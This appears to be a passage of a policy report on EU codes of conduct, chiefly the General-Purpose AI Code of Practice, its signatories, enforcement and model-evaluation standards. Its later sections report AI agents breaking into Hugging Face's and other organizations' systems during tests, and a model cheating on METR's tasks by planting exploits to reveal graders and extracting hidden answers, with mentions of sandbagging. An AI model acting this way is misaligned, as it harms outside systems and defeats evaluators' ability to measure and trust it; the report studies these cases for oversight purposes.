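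Other provisions put stronger pressure on large platforms to join codes. Article 35 lists cooperation through codes among the ways a platform may mitigate a risk. Article 37 requires platforms to pay for an independent audit, at least once a year, of their compliance with both their legal duties and any commitments under a code. The preamble says that joining a code does not in itself create a presumption of compliance, but the Commission may take into account a refusal to participate "without proper explanations". A large platform can therefore decline to join if it can defend its own measures.

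The Commission and the Board brought the revised hate speech code under the DSA on 20 January 2025. EU Reporter's *Commission welcomes the integration of the revised Code of conduct* (2025) lists X among the code's 12 signatories. They endorsed the disinformation code on 13 February, but X was not among its signatories. The disinformation code's commitments became subject to audit on 1 July. According to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), full adherence to the code may count as an appropriate measure against risk.

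Several companies reduced their commitments before the audits began. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares the commitments that large platforms signed up to in 2022 with those they signed up to in January 2025. Google and Microsoft were among those that withdrew from fact-checking commitments. Interface reports that the main argument for withdrawing was the legal risk attached to audits. It finds this argument unconvincing because a company that drops a measure it helped to write must prove that another measure is good enough.

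The companies may still have been right that dropping commitments would make them safer. If a platform drops ten of its 30 commitments, the auditor checks only the remaining 20 and may find that it kept them all, a better result than 25 out of 30. Article 35 requires only that measures be reasonable, proportionate and effective, although Democracy Reporting International argues that the substitute for a dropped commitment must be at least as effective as the original. There is also no standard method yet for auditing commitments under a code, so the cost of keeping one is hard to predict.

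### Codes of conduct under the GDPR

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives codes a more formal structure. Under Article 40, an association representing a category of companies drafts a code that explains what the law requires of them. It submits the draft to a national data protection authority, which approves it if the safeguards are sufficient. If the code covers several member states, the authority must first obtain an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. The Commission may then give such a code general validity in the Union, a power it no longer has under the AI Act.

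Article 41 provides for a specialized body to monitor the companies that join a code. The data protection authority accredits this body only if it is independent, has the necessary expertise and has procedures for checking members and handling complaints. When a member breaks the code, the monitoring body must act, if necessary by suspending or excluding the member, and must inform the authority. The authority keeps its own powers and can fine a company even if the monitoring body considers it compliant.

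The EU Cloud Code of Conduct, for example, applies to cloud providers that process personal data for their customers. The Belgian data protection authority approved it in May 2021, after a favorable opinion from the Board, and accredited SCOPE Europe to monitor it. A provider can use its adherence to the code as one element in proving that it offers the "sufficient guarantees" the GDPR requires. Customers may hire only processors that offer these guarantees, so adherence has some commercial value. Authorities must also take adherence into account when they decide on a fine.

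*The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes GDPR codes as the closest precedent for codes under the AI Act, because both tie voluntary commitments to specific legal duties. But the AI Act leaves monitoring to the Commission instead of using accredited bodies like those under the GDPR.

| | Hate speech code, 2016–2024 | Disinformation code, 2018–June 2025 | Both platform codes under the DSA | GDPR codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
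| Legal hook | None for the code itself; national law already banned the content | None | DSA Articles 35, 37 and 45 | GDPR Articles 40 and 41 |
| Who drafts | The Commission and the companies | Companies and trade associations; from 2022 a wider group of signatories | Signatories, with encouragement from the Commission and the Board | Industry associations; an authority approves |
| Who monitors | Outside organizations, through test reports | Signatories, through their own reports, which the Commission reviews | Independent auditors, the Commission and the Board | An accredited body and the data protection authority |
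| What a signatory gains | Mainly reputation | Mainly reputation | Adherence may count as risk mitigation | Evidence of compliance, and consideration when an authority sets a fine |
| What happens on withdrawal | No legal penalty | No legal penalty; possible political attention | A large platform must defend its other measures against systemic risk | The company loses that evidence but keeps all its legal duties |

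### When a code changes conduct

None of these reviews compares signatories with similar companies that did not sign, so no one can say precisely how much effect the codes had. Interface concludes that there is still too little evidence to tell whether the codes change companies' incentives or only produce paperwork. The differences between commitments are still informative.

Companies changed most visibly where they had promised a specific action that outsiders could check. For example, an organization can report a post and see the next day whether the platform has reviewed it, and anyone can check whether a platform has a library of political advertisements. Companies demonstrated less progress on promises such as helping users think critically, where only they held the data and they had not agreed how to measure success.

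The improvement did not last, even with outside testing. Reviews got faster until 2020 and then slowed for two years, as measured by the same method, and the Commission could do little beyond publishing the figures. A target closer to what the companies had already achieved, such as 85% of reviews within 24 hours, would at least have made the decline a breach.

Legal consequences might have helped, but companies' retreat in January 2025 suggests that such consequences also affect what companies are willing to promise. If a company can choose its commitments one by one, stricter checks give it a reason to choose fewer. This matters less under the GDPR because a company that rejects a code still has detailed legal duties.

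### Preparing binding rules or delaying them

Voluntary codes can be defended as preparation for legislation because legislators learned from them. Wahl, in the legal journal eucrim, reported that the 2020 monitoring results on hate speech would feed into the planned DSA, and that the Commission was considering how to make all platforms set up effective procedures for handling reports. Monitoring had shown that only Facebook systematically told users what became of their reports. The DSA later regulated this feedback. The voluntary libraries of political ads showed which definitions and data were missing, and the EU has since legislated on political advertising too.

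Critics can cite the same record to argue that codes delay regulation. YouTube still answered only 13.5% of reports in 2022, six years after signing the hate speech code. The 2018 disinformation code was meant in part to give researchers access to data, but the Commission found in 2020 that the platforms had not achieved this, and Botan and Meyer still rated three of the four companies "low" on arrangements for access to sensitive data in 2024. During those years, the platforms could say that a process was under way. Shortly before the disinformation code gained its new legal status, EDMO (2025) warned that without stronger enforcement the code might remain "performative rather than impactful".

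The charge of delay holds, however, only if the EU could and would have legislated earlier. That is plausible for researchers' access, which does not require anyone to decide which speech is false. It is much less plausible for disinformation in general, because a law restricting misleading but otherwise lawful speech would have met serious free-expression objections. The evidence that the codes prepared the way for legislation is stronger for hate speech and political advertising, where binding rules followed and addressed faults that monitoring had exposed.

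Unlike the earlier codes, the AI Act's Code was drafted after the duties for model providers had become law, so it cannot delay those duties. It could still delay the standards meant to replace it if the Commission and the providers come to find it good enough.

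## The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The European Commission appointed independent experts to write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and let companies and civil society groups comment on their drafts. By contrast, the companies that signed the first disinformation code had drafted it themselves. The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code on 10 July 2025. Signatories and the AI Office now meet regularly to discuss how to apply it, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act obligations that the Code covers.

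### Drafting by independent chairs

Work on the code began on 30 September 2024 with an online plenary. Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice* reported that nearly 1,000 participants would contribute, including model providers, industry representatives, academics, civil society groups and independent experts. Chairs and vice-chairs with experience in industry, academia and policymaking led four working groups. These leaders included Marietje Schaake, a technology policy specialist at Stanford University, and Markus Anderljung of the AI governance research organization GovAI, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the safety research group FAR.AI.

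Participants could comment but had no vote. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs asked for written feedback by 15 January 2025 and warned that they might not adopt it. Because they had little time after the first round, they mainly clarified measures, added missing detail and refined how far a provider's burden should depend on its size and the risk its models pose (proportionality).

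The third draft followed in March. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs attributed "substantial changes" to feedback. They removed the key performance indicators, which outsiders could have used to measure a signatory's progress, and said the final Code would not contain any. The policy website Digital Watch reports this in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and lists two commitments for all providers and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk. In place of the indicators, the chairs sharpened the commitments on reporting. They also added a form in which providers can document a model in one place.

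These changes made the Code less burdensome for companies, but they also created a problem already seen with the disinformation code, whose signatories' reports lacked the figures needed to judge results. Without agreed indicators, the AI Office has to judge signatories largely from their own reports.

Other critics thought the third draft required too little of providers. It made considering some risks optional, including harm to fundamental rights and democracy. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that these risks are central to what the Act requires providers to assess. The final Code requires signatories to consider harm to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but does not include it among the four risks that they must assess for every model.

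The final text has 12 commitments instead of 18. The Act required codes to be ready by 2 May 2025. The chairs finished about ten weeks late, which left providers only 23 days to study the text before their duties began. During those 23 days, the Commission and the AI Board assessed the Code as adequate.

### Three chapters and ten commitments

Separate groups of chairs wrote the three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters have one commitment each and cover all providers' duties under Article 53. Under the Transparency chapter, signatories fill in a Model Documentation Form for each model and keep it for at least ten years, as the *Overview of the Code of Practice* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, explains. The Copyright chapter covers, among other things, web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, and how they respond to rights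 holders' opt-outs.

The Safety and Security chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. It contains the other ten commitments:

1. **Safety and Security Framework:** write, apply and update a document on how the company assesses and manages systemic risk.
2. **Risk identification:** find the systemic risks that the model could pose and describe how the harm could come about.
3. **Risk analysis:** estimate each risk from model evaluations, other research and monitoring after release.
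4. **Risk acceptance:** decide by criteria set in advance whether the risks are acceptable, and proceed only if they are.
5. **Safety mitigations:** build safeguards into the model and its release.
6. **Security mitigations:** protect the model against theft and unauthorized access.
7. **Model reports:** tell the AI Office about the model's risks and safeguards before placing it on the market.
8. **Responsibility allocation:** decide who in the company is responsible for systemic risk, and give them the means to act.
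9. **Serious incident reporting:** track serious incidents and report them within set deadlines.
10. **Documentation and transparency:** keep records, and publish summaries where others need them to manage risk.

Each commitment consists of numbered measures, which contain most of the detail. Measure 8.1, for example, covers defining responsibilities. The AI Office refers to measures by number when it explains how to apply the Code.

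### Signatories and refusals

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported on 1 August 2025. In September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contained 21 companies that had signed all three chapters:

- **US companies:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER
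- **Companies from elsewhere:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias

*GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on EU digital rules, counted 29 signatories in February. The current list is shorter, either because several companies have since left it or because the two counts followed different rules. The Commission cautions that new signatures may take time to appear, but that would not explain the difference. All the best-known developers that signed in 2025 are still on the list.

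xAI, the company behind the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said in July 2025 that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It therefore has to show by other adequate means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Euronews reported that the company said the Code would hold back innovation and described Europe as "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta also objected to legal uncertainty and to measures that go beyond the Act. The last objection has some force in principle, because a code is supposed to explain existing duties, but refusing to sign does not remove those duties.

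Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article from early 2026. None of them was on the Commission's list in September. The Code therefore covers most leading American developers and the best-known European ones, but no major Chinese developer.

A signature shows what a company has promised. Shortly before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* on OpenAI's account of how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, OpenAI writes that its frameworks turn principles into decisions on risk assessment, safeguards and incident response. The AI Office would need evidence from inside the company to confirm OpenAI's own descriptions.

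### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office announced a Signatory Taskforce on 2 February 2026. The Office chairs the group, which is meant to ensure that companies apply the Code coherently. A document called the Vademecum sets out the group's rules of procedure and lists its members.

At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Taskforce discussed what providers should learn from how people use a model after its release. CADE, a project that follows digital policy for civil society, reports in *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* that the AI Office thinks such information could support monitoring and risk assessment, and complement the tests a provider runs before release. For instance, a provider might find that users combine a model with tools that its testers never tried.

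The trade outlet Digital Magazin gives a stronger account of the same discussion. It first reports that usage analysis *can* form part of monitoring under Measure 3.5, then concludes that providers *must* observe how people use their models. Measure 3.5 does commit signatories to monitoring after release. But on the more cautious account, the AI Office only described usage analysis as one useful kind of evidence and did not add a duty to analyze all usage.

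The Taskforce also discussed marginal-risk clauses, which some companies use to reserve the right to release a riskier model than their own rules would normally allow if competitors already offer comparably unsafe ones. These companies argue that one more such model adds little danger. According to Digital Magazin, the AI Office accepts this only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements on evidence and procedure, and pointing to a competitor is not enough. The AI Office has not yet presented a final method for deciding whether two models are comparably unsafe, so a company can't know beforehand whether its evidence would suffice.

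The copyright discussion concerned Measure 1.3(4). It requires signatories to publish information about their crawlers and how these respond to robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner specifies which pages crawlers should not visit. Signatories must also give rights holders a way to be notified automatically when this information changes. The Code already contained these requirements, so the AI Office was explaining the text more than settling a dispute.

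### The Commission's report on Commitment 8

On 28 October, the European Commission also published a much longer interpretation of a single commitment. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) addresses how companies should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification.

Under Measure 8.1, a signatory must define and assign four responsibilities, and describe the arrangement in its Safety and Security Framework:

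- **Risk oversight:** supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk
- **Risk ownership:** managing the risks of particular models
- **Risk support and monitoring:** helping the risk owners and checking their work as it proceeds
- **Risk assurance:** giving the supervisors an independent view of whether the arrangements are adequate

In a large company, a board committee might hold the oversight role, while the executive in charge of a model owns its risks. A central risk team could provide support and monitoring, and internal auditors could provide assurance. This division matters most when a release is urgent, because nobody is in a position to object if the executive who wants to release the model is also the only person who judges its safety.

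Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 covers risk culture, meaning whether people in the company take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. An outsider would find this culture much harder to check than an organization chart or a budget.

The report interprets the measures as lawyers interpret EU legislation, by examining the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of each measure. It then considers proportionality and the principle of *effet utile*, under which a rule should have practical effect. It also compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It uses the results to set priorities for all three measures and to write a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

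The checklist is not binding, because a report cannot add duties to the Act or to a voluntary code. A company that departs from it would still be wise to record why, since the Commission published the checklist and supervises the company.

These interpretations develop the Code without changing its wording. Changes to the text fall under the review clause in Article 56(8) of the Act, which specifies neither an interval for them nor who must agree to a new version. In September 2026, the Commission was still offering the July 2025 text.

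### The first information requests

An implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, just after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarizes the regulation, which governs how providers must give the Commission access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how it conducts proceedings that may end in a fine. The AI Office also opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from downstream providers.

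Mätzler, a partner in a firm that represents model providers, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is too late because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

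There were two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned safety and security. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays an interview that Virkkunen gave to Euractiv, lists the main subjects:

- cybersecurity and the protection of physical infrastructure
- measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model
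- the access that outside evaluators receive, and what the company does with their safety recommendations
- monitoring of how people use a model after release

The other set concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that it went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. They had to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law.

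The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not asked every leading developer about safety because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. A company could therefore avoid a formal request by talking to the AI Office beforehand, so even one that rejects the Code has a reason to cooperate.

Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq reports that the recipient of a simple request about an *AI system* need not reply, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer, while providers of *models* can be fined for ignoring a request. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes a request as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. It does not mean that the Commission has found a breach.

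In October, attention shifted to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organizations during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies. "Investigating" may be too strong, since according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission had only asked for information. The letters again covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, so it's not entirely clear how much they differed from those of August.

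The companies may have a legal defense, because the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover these incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's opposing view that the Act applies if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. Both companies have signed the Code, but that would not settle the question, because the Commission can fine a provider only for breaching the Act.

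On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, which Virkkunen announced in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had answered the earlier requests, and the AI Office was analyzing their replies. They had also reported incidents as required, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It now wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which affected Europe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

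No fine or finding of a breach had followed by late November. Uuk also describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other organizations urged EU leaders to ensure the Commission goes further if necessary, from evaluating models to imposing fines and removing models from the market. The signatories warned that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims.

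### The Code compared with a harmonized standard

| | The Code | A harmonized standard |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Independent chairs whom the Commission appointed | Experts from national standards bodies |
| Voting | None; the Commission and the AI Board assess the finished text | National standards bodies vote |
| Time to write | Just over nine months | Often three years or more |
| Revision | The AI Office encourages it; the Act sets no procedure | New drafting, a new vote and a new citation in the Official Journal |
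| Precision | Mostly steps to take, with few numbers | Can set a test and a limit, if the experts agree on them |
| Public access | Free online | Usually for sale, with a right of access through the EU institutions |
| Legal effect | Helps to demonstrate compliance | Presumption of conformity once the Commission has cited it |

The estimate of three years or more comes from the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The chairs' speed was an advantage, given that JTC 21 missed its deadline for high-risk systems. The chairs could settle disagreements themselves, whereas a standards committee needs a text that enough national bodies will support. The slower procedure, however, gives countries and industries a formal chance to stop a draft they dislike.

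The speaker in the FAR.AI talk called the Code "very outcome focused" because it leaves companies room to innovate. The Code states aims and leaves many methods open, but it seldom sets a measurable threshold such as the limit on lead in food. Incident reporting is an exception, with deadlines of two to 15 days depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A standard would not automatically be more exact, because a committee without reliable tests could also only describe a process.

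Anyone can read the Code, including researchers who want to check a company's claims, whereas national standards bodies usually sell standards. This difference has narrowed since 2024, when the Court of Justice recognized an overriding public interest in access to harmonized standards in a case about documents that the Commission held.

### Whether the Taskforce's readings are an informal standard

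The AI Office's interpretations of the Code could come to work like a standard even though no standards body has adopted them. The Office explains a measure to signatories and publishes an account of the meeting, and companies then adjust their procedures to match. Events in 2026 fit this pattern. In July, the Taskforce discussed monitoring models after release, and in August the Commission asked developers about it. This doesn't prove that the discussion led to the question, since the Code already covered monitoring.

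The Code may also affect companies that have not signed it. Interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* expects that other ways of demonstrating compliance may face greater scrutiny, and that most providers will therefore find the Code the practical choice. An official deciding whether Meta's methods are "adequate" will probably compare them with those of signatories.

The readings so far, however, are too loose to serve as a standard. Two inspectors could apply "exceptional circumstances" differently, and the suggestion that usage data could be helpful doesn't specify how much a company should collect. The checklist for Measure 8.1 is the closest to a standard, because a company can go through it item by item. None of these texts carries a presumption of conformity, and the AI Office can change its position without a vote.

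A more serious objection is that nearly 1,000 participants could comment on the Code, but its application is now left to the regulator and the companies it regulates. The resulting interpretations also affect rights holders, downstream providers, outside safety researchers and companies that refused to sign, none of whom are members. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* records that when the Code appeared, Virkkunen called it "aligned with their needs", referring to the stakeholders who had helped to design it. That claim is harder to make about interpretations in which most of those stakeholders have no say.

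The AI Office can reply that regulators routinely explain rules to the companies they supervise, and that large technology companies are also prominent in standards committees. It interpreted marginal-risk clauses strictly, which would be surprising if the signatories were steering its interpretation. But outsiders learn of an interpretation only once the AI Office publishes its account, and they can't tell which arguments the companies made or whether an earlier version was stricter. The AI Office could answer much of the objection by publishing drafts of important interpretations for comment, as the chairs did with the Code itself.

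## Standardizing model evaluation

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk using "standardised protocols and tools", but it doesn't name any. "Standardised" probably means that a provider settles its procedure in advance, writes it down and applies it in the same way to each model. It can hardly mean that the protocol must come from a standards body, because the European bodies had written none for these models when the duty took effect in August 2025. Under that reading, every provider would have been in breach from the first day.

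Research groups and government institutes have published procedures of this kind. But they leave evaluators to decide details that can change a result by a large factor, and the most developed procedures cover only part of what providers have to test.

### What the Code requires

For now, the Code has the most detailed rules. Under Measure 3.2, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, signatories must test a model's capabilities (what it can do), propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (what its setting lets it do, for example through access to tools) or effects, as the risk requires. They can use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, red-teaming, in which testers attack the model's safeguards, or human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. Some testing must be open-ended, so that testers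 may find behavior nobody predicted.

Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test, external validity means that the result carries over to real use, and reproducibility means that another team can obtain it again. The appendix does not set a measure for any of these properties. It applies to the full risk assessment before release, but the lighter checks that signatories run during development do not have to follow it.

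The appendix is more specific on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A model that fails a hacking task after a one-line prompt may succeed with clearer instructions, more computing time and a tool for running code. Signatories must elicit at least as much ability as the relevant attackers could, and test the model with tools at least as capable as those it will have in products. If the risk scenario involves criminals who can retrain a model, the testers must retrain it too. They must also minimize the risk that the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging).

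Evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code accepts as evidence a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having developed a recognized evaluation method, or three years of work in the field. Teams must have enough computing power, staff and time, and the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. They also need adequate access to the model, which may include its internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues for such access because sending prompts and reading the answers can miss latent risks.

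Independent external evaluators must also test the model. Interface reported during the drafting that this requirement was the most contentious measure and that industry opposition was growing. The final Code keeps it but allows two exceptions. A signatory can skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code. It can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

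Finally, signatories report all relevant results to the AI Office, with an explanation of how they elicited and scored the model and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. These rules give the AI Office a good deal to check, but they don't specify evaluation methods closely enough to ensure that two competent teams would get the same score.

### What a test standard must fix

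*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the closest thing to a shared procedure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes and other public bodies from nine countries and the EU, wrote it for outside evaluators who run existing tests. Its advice covers most of the questions a standard would have to settle.

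| Element | Why it affects the result | What the International Network advises |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Exam questions on viruses do not show whether a model can guide laboratory work | Define the quantity beforehand and state what the test leaves out |
| Task set | Easy tasks cannot separate strong models, and tasks seen in training inflate scores | Check difficulty and variety; keep questions or answers private |
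| Tools and harness (the software that connects the model to the task) | A model without memory or tools may fail a task it could otherwise do | Keep them constant or adapt them, depending on the purpose |
| Computing budget | More reasoning generally improves performance | Report the reasoning effort |
| Number of runs | A model can answer the same question differently each time | Run each item several times, within the budget |
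| Scoring rule | One success in several attempts is easier than steady success | Choose a rule that fits the quantity; check automated graders against people |
| Uncertainty | A small test cannot support fine distinctions | Give standard errors or intervals |
| Reporting | Nobody can repeat a test without its settings | Keep full logs, the model version and all settings |

The scoring rule alone can triple a model's score. Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of independent attempts. Its average success rate is 20%, but if the evaluator counts the task as solved whenever at least one of five attempts succeeds, the score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The higher figure is more informative about an attacker who can check each attempt and try again, such as someone writing malicious code, while the average is more informative about an attacker who gets only one chance. Because no single rule fits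 every risk, a standard can instead require the evaluator to derive the rule from the risk scenario. Developers already report results of this kind, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes best-of-five results in weapons-related tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An evaluation score is more precise when the evaluation has more tasks. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or five percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 40% to 60%. Halving the width of that interval requires 400 tasks.

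Thorough elicitation makes this harder. Evaluators who adjust prompts until the score improves may just be fitting them to the test, so the International Network advises tuning on one set of tasks and reporting results on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests starting with 70–80% of tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, but it says the absolute number of tasks matters more. With 100 tasks, about 25 would remain for the final result, and the 95% interval around a score of 50% would run from about 30% to 70%. A standard would do better to limit the width of this interval than to fix the percentages, because evaluators would then have to find enough tasks for both purposes.

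### How scoring changed METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the research organization METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness.

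METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
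|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, and the highest estimate is more than 20 times greater than the lowest.

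Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the environment had been secure. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding a hidden test suite is itself some evidence of hacking skill. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

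METR concluded that none of the numbers was a robust measurement. It still judged, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. This expert judgment is reasonable, but it would be an awkward basis for a presumption of conformity because the test itself was inconclusive.

A standard could deal with this in advance by requiring evaluators to repair the environment and repeat the affected tasks or, if they cannot, to report the result under every defensible rule. It could also set a cheating rate above which the test doesn't count. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar limit for contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. Under its scheme, contamination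 of 40% or more voids a benchmark. No one yet knows the right limit for cheating, and METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts also influences how often a model cheats.

The evaluation also shows that an outside test can fall short of independent oversight. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, which is more access than ordinary customers get. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

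Under the Code, agreements can protect commercial secrets, but evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. For the separate testing that continues after release, the Code generally lets a signatory delay publication by at most 30 business days. A standard could apply the same limit to evaluations before release and restrict a provider's review to trade secrets and security.

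### How the harness changed GPT-6 Astra's score

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The Code lists the ability to learn new tasks among the possible sources of systemic risk, though the benchmark doesn't measure such risk directly. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

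The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher score came from a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning across requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
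| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness, and the higher-scoring setup cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the mechanism in July with an earlier model. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but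 ARC Prize's own results for Astra also indicate that the harness affects scores.

Readers can easily miss that two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that same harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

Both scores are legitimate because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The Code needs both kinds of result. Its elicitation rules require testers to match the tools of the expected product, which favors the Provider Adapter. Its "similarly safe" exception depends on comparing two models' benchmark scores, which is valid only if the models were tested under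 comparable conditions.

Suppose a provider's older model scores 40% with its reasoning preserved. Its new model scores 35% in a harness that discards the reasoning, but would score 97% in one that preserves it. If the provider compares only the 40% and 35% scores, the new model looks no more capable, and the provider might skip external evaluation. The Code should prevent this, because it applies its evaluation rules to these benchmarks too and requires a safety margin. But it doesn't expressly require the same harness for both models. A standard could add this requirement in one sentence, by calling for each model's scores under a common harness and under the best one available for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them.

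### Which capabilities public benchmarks cover

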